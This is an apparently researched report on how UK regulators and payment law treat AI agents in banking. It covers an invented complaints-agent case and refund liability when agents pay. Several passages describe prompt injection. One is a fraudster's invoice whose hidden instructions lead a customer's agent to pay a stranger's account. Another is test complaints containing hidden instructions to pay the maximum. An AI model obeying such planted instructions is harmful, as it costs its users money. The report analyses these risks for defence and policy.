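The October guidance warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. *FCA's Mills Review*, by the law firm Freeths, likewise describes AI as becoming an operational resilience and outsourcing issue. The rules on operational resilience and outsourcing are older than AI agents and were developed mostly with call centres, payment processors and cloud computing in mind.

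A firm outsources when a supplier performs a process that the firm would otherwise perform itself. If the process is critical or important, a bank has to supervise the supplier, keep access to the relevant data, and be able to end the arrangement without harming customers. The Consumer Duty and the resilience rules apply whether or not an arrangement counts as outsourcing, so a bank that buys access to a model and runs the agent itself would gain very little by arguing that this is a software purchase.

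Under the resilience rules, banks, insurers, payment firms and the largest investment firms must identify their important business services and set the maximum tolerable disruption to each. They must stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. If a bank sets a one-day limit on payment outages and then makes an agent essential to checking payments, it needs to know what would happen if the agent's model were unavailable for two days.

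Switching to another model is not a fully reliable backup, because the replacement may run on the same cloud and may respond differently to the instructions the bank wrote for the original. The bank would have to test the backup as often as the main model, or keep enough trained employees to do the work by hand.

Firms should also plan for the end of an agent project. The research firm Gartner forecast that companies across all industries would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value, according to Reuters. A small supplier could easily go out of business if many of its customers cancelled their projects.

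Under the regime for critical third parties, a designated company, such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services, has to report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms affected. A bank would still have to rely on its contract or its own tests to learn about smaller changes, such as an update that makes an agent slightly more likely to refuse a refund.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

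The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026 and updated them on 1 December. They cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (Latham & Watkins, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, republished by LawFuel, 2026).

Besides supervision, industry contacts and the AI Lab, the FCA used an online survey called the AI Input Zone. It wanted firms to say what was working, where they had difficulties and where more clarity would help. It planned to share practice on topics such as testing models, monitoring outcomes, treating vulnerable customers fairly and explaining decisions made with AI.

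The AI Lab probably contributed more detail than breadth. When the FCA launched AI Live Testing, it planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. These firms had volunteered to work with the regulator, so they may be more careful than average. The rest of the evidence seems to have been much broader. In October, lawyers expected the FCA to take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it had found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. The FCA called them "areas for improvement", a much milder term, and a firm could be counted without having broken any rule.

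O'Hanlon reported on 30 November that the FCA had called for clear limits on agents and for consumer control. This also makes commercial sense, because Mills had found that consumers will not adopt financial agents until trust, control and access are right.

A limit is most useful when the customer can state it in a sentence. For example, a customer might let a savings agent move up to £500 a month between three named accounts, provided the current account never falls below £1,000. Revoking an agent's authority can be hard because the agent may already have scheduled transactions. If the customer presses "stop" on Friday evening, the bank must also deal with the transfer scheduled for Monday.

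Testing before launch can catch common errors but may miss rare ones. If a bank runs 500 randomly chosen test cases, it has less than a 1% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 100, but about a 61% chance of missing one that affects one in 1,000. An agent with the rarer fault that deals with 50,000 customers a month would go wrong for about 50 of them. A firm can improve its chances of finding faults by including more of the cases it worries about, but it still needs limits and monitoring for the faults it did not think of.

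Like the November page, the examples are not binding, but they could still count against a firm in an enforcement case. The FCA said of a similar collection in March that the examples created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mortgage Solutions' *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (2026). A firm can therefore use a different method if it works. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

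### A complaints agent, from approval to redress

Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reports that complaints handling is one of the uses of AI under examination. Complaints handling is also a good test of the rules, because a customer who complains already thinks something has gone wrong. The following example is invented.

A bank that receives 1,000 complaints a week about account fees might want an agent to read each one, check the account, and either refund the fee or reject the complaint. The complaints rules would still apply in full, so the bank must investigate competently and impartially, normally give a final answer within eight weeks, and tell customers about their right to go to the Ombudsman.

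**Approval.** The head of customer operations, a senior manager, is responsible for the agent. The bank caps the agent's refunds at £100 in its payment system and sends anything larger to an employee. It tests the agent on 500 old complaints that experienced staff have already decided, including many from vulnerable customers and some with hidden instructions to pay the maximum. The agent starts with 5% of new complaints and takes on the rest over two months. Every rejection letter explains how to reach a person.

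**Monitoring.** At first the agent upholds about 40% of complaints, as the staff did. Then the supplier updates the model, and the new version treats short complaints as lacking evidence. Customers the bank has recorded as vulnerable tend to write shorter complaints, so the change affects them most.

| Group | Complaints a week | Upheld before the update | Upheld after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
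| Vulnerable customers | 100 | 40 (40%) | 15 (15%) |
| Other customers | 900 | 360 (40%) | 360 (40%) |
| All customers | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 375 (37.5%) |

The failure lowers the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a weekly change of that size, so a manager who saw only the bottom row would have little reason to worry. The fall among vulnerable customers is far too large to be chance. A bank that checked the groups separately every week would notice after about 25 wrong rejections, compared with about 150 if it checked every six weeks.

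**Redress.** The bank goes back to the earlier version of the model. It doesn't know which decisions were wrong, so after six weeks employees reread all 510 rejected complaints in the vulnerable group to find the 150 or so that deserved a refund. At £60 each, the refunds would come to about £9,000, perhaps plus compensation for distress. The bank should contact these customers itself, because people who have just been rejected may not try again. It can try to recover the cost from the supplier later, but the customers should not have to wait for that.

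The bank also has to ask why the problem lasted six weeks. If the manager had arranged notice of updates, a quick test of each version and weekly figures for vulnerable customers, but an analyst misread one of the reports, the manager would have a good case for having taken reasonable steps. The case would be much weaker if the manager had looked only at how quickly the agent closed complaints and relied on the supplier's assurances for everything else.

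Requiring an employee to approve every rejection might not have prevented this. The short complaints contained little evidence, so each rejection would have looked plausible to a busy employee. The pattern showed up only when someone compared the groups.

### Are these duties too vague?

Firms have complained that they cannot tell what the existing rules mean for AI. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* lists regulatory clarity as one of four common themes at an AI Sprint the FCA held in 2025. Banks, insurers and investment firms told the industry group TheCityUK much the same in 2026, and its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* lists the need for "targeted clarity" on existing frameworks as a key theme. Latham & Watkins also wrote that firms welcomed the absence of AI rules but found it hard to apply the existing rules to new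 and untested situations.

This complaint is fair, and vague duties are harder on small firms than on large ones. A large bank can pay lawyers to work out what "reasonable steps" means for a model that changes every week. A small firm may just decide not to use agents, or use them without knowing whether it complies. Vague duties also become harder for managers to accept as the regulator moves from mostly giving feedback to enforcement, which can put their careers at risk.

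The FCA replies that principles let firms adapt as the technology changes. The variety of uses also supports its case. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, said that insurers use AI in many functions with different risks, and that each use needs its own controls. A single rule on testing would probably be too strict for an agent that sorts emails and too weak for one that rejects claims.

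The industry is not entirely consistent either. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial firms, warned against adding regulation or guidance on agents too early and wanted supervisors to concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". That is a sensible request, but regulators can't provide much clarity without publishing more guidance, and some firms will think it came too early.

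The objection is weakest for basic controls. A bank does not need more guidance to know that it should cap an agent's refunds, test the agent before launch, check how vulnerable customers fare and be able to switch the agent off. Freshfields also thought that regulators' publications were making their expectations of firms that deploy AI increasingly clear.

Firms have a much better point when they say that a manager cannot tell from the duties how many test cases to run after a minor update, how much a supplier must disclose before the firm can rely on it, or when an employee's approval has become a formality. The FCA could answer such questions with worked examples that include numbers, without turning the numbers into rules. It could describe a firm that tested an agent on 500 cases, explain why that was or was not enough, and update the example when the technology changes.

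## When a customer's agent gives a bank instructions

A bank can test its own AI agent before launch and switch it off if something goes wrong. It has much less control over a customer's agent. The bank did not choose that agent, has no contract with the company behind it, and may not know that software sent the instruction. In November the FCA told firms to prepare for customers who deal with them through agents.

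The security think tank RUSI reported in a commentary on 2 December 2026, *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, that John Lewis, a department store, said 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier. The share is still small, so banks have some time to prepare, but its growth suggests they may not have much.

### What firms need to work out

According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to decide how they will recognise an agent, how they will find out what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do, and how they will help customers when there is a problem. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

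Recognising an agent can be difficult. If a customer has given an agent their password, the bank sees an ordinary login, perhaps from an unfamiliar device. One chief executive joked to Mills that financial services might need a Turing test, which checks whether someone can tell a machine from a person by conversation. If the agent connects through an authorised payment firm, that firm identifies itself to the bank, but the bank still can't tell from the connection whether a person or a model chose the payment.

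Addleshaw Goddard take the Mills Review to mean that firms need two identities, a digital identity for the customer who grants the authority and a separate "Agent ID" for the software. UK law does not currently define agent identity. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have already launched frameworks for agents, so a shop may have to choose between competing systems before a common standard exists. In October, Liang (2026) reported in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wanted clearer rules because agents raise new questions about authorisation, delegation and liability.

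Even a bank that knows whose agent it is dealing with may not know what the customer allowed, a problem that speakers at a US banking conference discussed in November. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) says a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Freshfields give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a holiday to Argentina below a certain price, using the most rewarding card in their wallet. The card issuer sees a payment to an airline but not the price limit, and the instruction doesn't say whether the agent may buy a ticket that the user can't cancel.

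Banks would find it much easier to check a short, structured permission that lists the accounts, recipients, maximum amounts and end date. They already do something similar for people who manage a relative's account under a power of attorney. The bank checks the document, records what the person may do and can give them their own login. An agent with its own login would be easier to recognise, and the bank could suspend it without locking the customer out. Customers would also need a way to reach the bank that does not depend on the agent, especially if they suspect the agent is the problem.

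An insurer that receives a £400 premium from a wallet that a customer's agent controls has to match the payment to the customer and may have to check where the money came from. If the customer later cancels the policy, the insurer must decide whether to send the refund to the customer's bank account or to the wallet, where the agent might spend it again.

Many British banks are restricting AI agents' access, according to FintecDaily. Some say they will block third parties, including agents, that they suspect of acting without the customer's consent or without FCA authorisation. The digital bank Starling pointed to its terms, which forbid customers from sharing their security details with any third party, human or otherwise.

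Banks cannot go much further than this. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, they must let authorised firms connect to payment accounts when the customer agrees, and can refuse only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. Starling's term need not conflict with that duty, because an authorised firm can send customers to their bank's own app to log in, so the agent never needs the password. The term would matter far more to a customer who had typed a password into an agent's browser and later wanted a refund.

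### What the FCA tells consumers

Business Quarter reported that the FCA's guidance for consumers covers both approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. Preset limits are more convenient, but how well they protect the customer depends on how the customer sets them. With a limit of £50 per payment, an agent that makes eight bad purchases in a weekend can still spend £400. A customer who wants to cap the loss also needs a limit on total spending, and ideally a list of permitted recipients.

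The choice between approving each payment and letting the agent pay within preset limits could also affect whether the customer gets a refund. If the customer reviews and approves a payment to a fake shop, the fraudster has deceived a person, and the law on refunds is fairly clear. If the agent makes the same payment without the customer reviewing it, the fraudster may have deceived only the software, and the customer might have a weaker claim. The FCA encourages people to check their protection first, but for some of these payments nobody can yet give them a definite answer.

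### Rules written for a human payer

Natalie Lewis, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, thinks the main obstacle to agent payments in the UK is that the payment rules assume a human authorises the payment, FintecDaily reported. This is a problem for both consent and authentication (how a bank checks who is paying).

Consent is the more flexible of the two. Under regulation 67 of the Payment Services Regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. Consent must take the form the customer and the bank have agreed, but it can come in advance, so the law doesn't require a person to approve every payment. As RUSI point out, the hard part is deciding what an advance consent covers. Permission to pay existing suppliers at bank details the customer has checked is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and customers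 may not make clear which they mean when they set up an agent.

Strong customer authentication fits agents less well. A bank must normally verify the payer with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, it must also link the check to a particular amount and recipient. A customer cannot authenticate a June payment in March if the agent has not yet chosen the shop or the price. The agent can ask the customer to authenticate each payment, but this removes much of the benefit of delegating. Otherwise, the bank can rely on an exemption, such as the one for recipients on the customer's trusted list.

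One bad solution is for the agent to obtain both factors, perhaps by using a saved password and reading a passcode from the customer's messages. The payment would pass the bank's check, but the bank would know only that something with access to the customer's devices had ordered it.

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the traditional legal sense. A court might instead treat an AI agent as the customer's tool, making its instructions the customer's own, or treat the company that runs the agent as the customer's representative. Under ordinary agency law, if a customer tells a bank that someone may act for them, the bank can usually rely on this, even if the customer has privately set that person a lower limit. Both approaches would tend to favour the bank in a dispute, unless the payment rules gave the customer more protection.

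In a related case, *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's own clear instruction without asking whether the payment is wise. But the bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a person acting for the customer is trying to defraud them. This duty would probably do little to protect a customer whose agent had made a mistake.

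Variable recurring payments come closest to a working model of delegated authority. The customer authenticates once and agrees limits, and the bank then enforces those limits however the agent behaves. If the limit is £250, the bank rejects a payment of £400. But the bank can only enforce simple limits, and cannot check whether a payment follows an instruction to buy "a quiet washing machine from a decent shop".

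The FCA has begun to loosen the authentication rules, but so far mainly for people who pay in person. In December 2025 it decided to let banks and other card providers that keep fraud low set their own contactless limits from March 2026, instead of a fixed limit of £100. This gives firms more responsibility for judging risk, which agents would also need, but it doesn't help an agent that pays online. The two-factor requirement is in legislation, which the Treasury consulted on in July but has not yet changed. Pinsent Masons reports that there was also a call at that month's Mansion House dinner to establish protocols for agents' payments.

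### A £400 bank transfer that goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a washing machine, and the agent sends £400 by bank transfer. UK law gives the customer two main ways to get the money back from a bank.

If the payment was **unauthorised**, the customer's bank must normally refund all of it by the end of the next business day. The bank can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss in some cases where someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. A customer who was grossly negligent with their security details can lose much more.

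If the customer authorised the payment because of a scam, it may be **authorised push payment fraud**. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for this fraud when the transfer is between UK accounts. Under the original terms, the customer's bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 and need not reimburse more than £85,000 per claim. It cannot deduct the excess if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam. The bank normally has five business days to pay, but can pause this period while it gathers information. The bank that received the money then pays half of the reimbursement.

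The result for a £400 transfer depends heavily on which rule applies. The figures below leave out the £35 deduction and any money recovered from the fraudster.

| How the law treats the payment | Customer gets back | Customer's bank pays | Receiving bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £400 | £400 | £0 |
| Push payment fraud, full excess | £300 | £150 | £150 |
| Push payment fraud, vulnerable customer | £400 | £200 | £200 |
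| Authorised, with no qualifying fraud | £0 | £0 | £0 |

#### The agent exceeded its authority

If a customer sets a limit of £250 and the agent spends £400 at a genuine shop, the reimbursement scheme for push payment fraud does not apply, because there is no fraudster. The customer has to show that the payment was unauthorised or seek the money from someone other than the bank.

The customer's claim to a refund depends largely on where they set the limit. If they agreed it with the bank and the bank let the payment through anyway, they have a strong claim to a full refund. If the limit existed only in the agent's app, the bank received a valid instruction through the agreed procedure and could not have known about the limit. The customer can still argue that they never consented to a £400 payment. The Regulations help a little, because a bank's record that someone used the customer's login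 does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. But they do not specify whether a limit the bank never saw is part of the consent, a question that is likely to come up often.

If an authorised payment initiation firm sent the order, the customer can still go to the bank first. The bank refunds an unauthorised payment and then claims compensation from the firm if it was responsible.

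A refund would leave the customer with both the £400 and the washing machine, and the shop might reasonably want one or the other. A claim against the agent's maker for the extra £150 might be fairer. Under consumer law, a company that provides a service must use reasonable care and skill, and ignoring a clear spending limit looks like a failure to do so. The customer would have to pursue that claim alone, probably without an ombudsman if the maker is unauthorised.

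#### The agent chose badly

This time the limit was £500, and the agent paid £400 for a machine that another shop sold for £320, or for one too wide to fit under the counter. The bank owes nothing, because the customer authorised the agent to make this kind of purchase and nobody committed fraud.

The customer has ordinary shopping rights. A consumer who buys goods online can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving them, which might solve the problem of the wide machine, apart from the cost of returning it. If the machine is faulty, the customer has further rights against the shop. Neither right helps a customer who finds out after the 14 days that a machine that works well was £80 too expensive.

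The customer might try to recover the £80 from the agent's maker, but it is unclear how good an agent's choices must be for its maker to have used reasonable care. The maker has probably met that standard if the agent only missed one cheaper offer, but may not have if the agent had the width of the space and ignored it. The customer would have a better case if the maker had advertised the agent as finding the best price, or if the agent had, without telling the customer, favoured a shop that paid for its place.

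#### A fraudster deceived someone, or something

If the shop was fake and the customer looked at it and approved the payment, the reimbursement scheme fits well because the fraudster deceived the customer. The customer should get at least £300. The bank can refuse if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but this is a high standard to meet.

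An agent may have helped cause such a loss. The shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its standalone website closed after Next acquired it. Fraudsters then set up copies of the site. According to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found in June that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shoppers. A customer who trusted such an answer and paid would still have been deceived in the ordinary sense, so the chatbot's involvement should not defeat the claim.

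The law is much less clear if only the agent was deceived. A fraudster might send the customer an email that looks like the shop's invoice, with hidden instructions for the agent to use different bank details. The agent follows them, and the customer never sees the invoice. RUSI discuss a similar example, in which a very small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000.

The bank could then reject both claims. It could say that the payment was authorised, because the customer had told the agent to pay the invoice, and that it was not push payment fraud, because the scheme's definition refers to a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" and no consumer saw the message. Each argument is plausible on its own, but if both succeed, the customer loses £400 despite having done less wrong than someone who approved a payment to a fake shop.

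The customer has two reasonable replies. Permission to pay the shop arguably did not cover paying a stranger, so the payment may have been unauthorised. Alternatively, deceiving the tool that someone uses to make payments could count as deceiving that person. Parliament dealt with a similar problem in criminal law through the Fraud Act 2006, under which a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a machine, with or without human involvement. The reimbursement scheme's definition has no equivalent wording.

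The second reply seems to fit the facts better, because this is a scam in which a fraudster redirects a payment, and the scheme makes the bank that held the fraudster's account share the cost. However, the customer's own bank has a financial incentive to reject both classifications, because it pays £400 if the payment was unauthorised, £150 if it was push payment fraud, and nothing if it was neither.

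A bank normally judges whether a customer was careless partly by how they responded to its warnings. But if an agent clicks through a warning that the account name does not match, it isn't clear that the customer has ignored anything. A bank that suspects fraud can delay a payment for up to four business days to investigate, and it would be wise to use that time to contact the customer through a channel the agent does not control.

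The Financial Ombudsman Service may give the first practical answers. It decides complaints according to what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so it has more freedom than a court to order a refund for a customer whose case falls between two definitions.

### If the agent paid by card

The rules on unauthorised payments also cover card payments, but the push payment scheme does not. A customer who paid by card would instead rely on the card scheme's rules and, for credit cards, on consumer credit law.

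Chargeback is a process under card scheme rules that lets the customer's card issuer reverse a payment, for example if goods never arrive or differ from their description. It can work for both debit and credit cards. It is not a legal right, and the shop can contest it. Chargeback could help with the fake shop, whether the fraudster deceived the customer or the agent, because no washing machine arrived. It would not normally help a customer who received exactly what the agent ordered.

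Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives a stronger right to people who pay by credit card. If an item's cash price is over £100 and no more than £30,000, the card company is generally liable along with the seller for a breach of contract or a misrepresentation. For a £400 washing machine, the customer can claim the full £400 from the card company, with no £100 excess.

An agent could weaken this protection without the customer noticing. Section 75 depends on a link between the customer, the card company and the seller. If a wallet company charges the customer's credit card and issues a one-time card for the agent to pay the seller, the card company may argue that the link is broken. Whether the link is broken depends on the contracts between the companies, which the customer will almost certainly never see. A wallet that passes on the customer's own card details is less likely to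 cause this problem.

Cards have an advantage if the agent exceeds its authority, because a payment over the spending limit on one of the card networks' new tokens would fail, leaving no refund to dispute. But legal clarity has not kept up with the technology. The Payments Association reported that only 41% of respondents had high confidence in liability frameworks.

### Who should pay?

The launch of Muse turned these questions into a public dispute. Around the start of December, David Postings, chief executive of UK Finance, asked in a speech why banks should bear all the liability when a fraud began on a technology platform and the platform's AI helped to complete the transaction. He wanted platforms to share it, and called on regulators and the government to divide responsibility before business models became entrenched, according to FintecDaily. Charlie Nunn, who runs Lloyds Banking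 Group, said in the same week that large technology companies did not have a good record of protecting customers.

Postings's demand conflicts less than it first appears to with UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), which warned against early rules but allowed for exceptions where there was real uncertainty. Liability is probably the clearest example. Still, banks seem more willing to support new rules that would apply to others.

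Banks have a real grievance from the last change in technology, because they and other payment firms refund victims of push payment fraud while the platforms where many of the scams begin do not have to contribute. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud* (2026) reported the trade body's finding that two thirds of these scams start on technology platforms. Platforms account for a smaller share of the money lost. In UK Finance's figures for 2023, online sources accounted for 76% of cases but only about 30% of losses, because many online scams involve cheap goods that never arrive.

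FintecDaily put losses from push payment fraud at over £1 billion in 2025, which looks more like the total for all payment fraud. UK Finance's figures for 2024 were about £450 million for push payment fraud and about £1.2 billion overall.

Banks also have a commercial reason to resist agents. Megha Kansal, a senior partner at McKinsey, told reporters that banks would lose significant revenue if agents moved some of their customers' idle deposits to accounts with better rates. A bank that warns about agents may be protecting its customers, its cheap deposits, or both. The same applies in the United States, where JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risk of a "liability transfer", as RUSI reported.

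Meta said it was still talking to regulators, but did not say who should pay. During the earlier argument over scams, it announced in 2024 that it would exchange fraud data with NatWest and Metro Bank. Technology companies can fairly point out that they do not hold the money or see who opened the receiving account, and that a bank can stop a suspicious transfer. That is a good reason for banks to keep paying something, but it does not justify platforms paying nothing when an agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice, because only the agent's maker can fix that weakness.

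Consumer groups have somewhat different priorities. Which?, a consumer organisation, made a formal complaint to the payments regulator in 2016 that helped lead to mandatory refunds, and has also pressed platforms to do more about scam advertising. What matters most to victims is that one company refunds them quickly. Sharing liability more fairly between companies could make refunds worse if customers first had to prove whether the bank, the wallet company or the model developer was at fault.

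Regulators have not said that technology companies will share the cost. But for ordinary scams, European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 that an online platform should be liable to a payment firm that has refunded a victim, if someone had told the platform about the fraudulent content and the platform did not remove it. That liability would not cover many agent frauds, because people might not know about the hidden text until the agent has paid.

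The best arrangement is probably for the bank to refund the customer first and then recover a share from the agent's maker if the agent caused the loss. UK law already works this way for unauthorised payments through payment initiation firms. The customer would not have to wait for the two banks and the maker to agree on their shares. If they split the £300 refund equally, each would pay £100. The arrangement would fail if the maker were a small developer with no money, so the law might have to require makers to hold insurance, as it already does for payment initiation firms.
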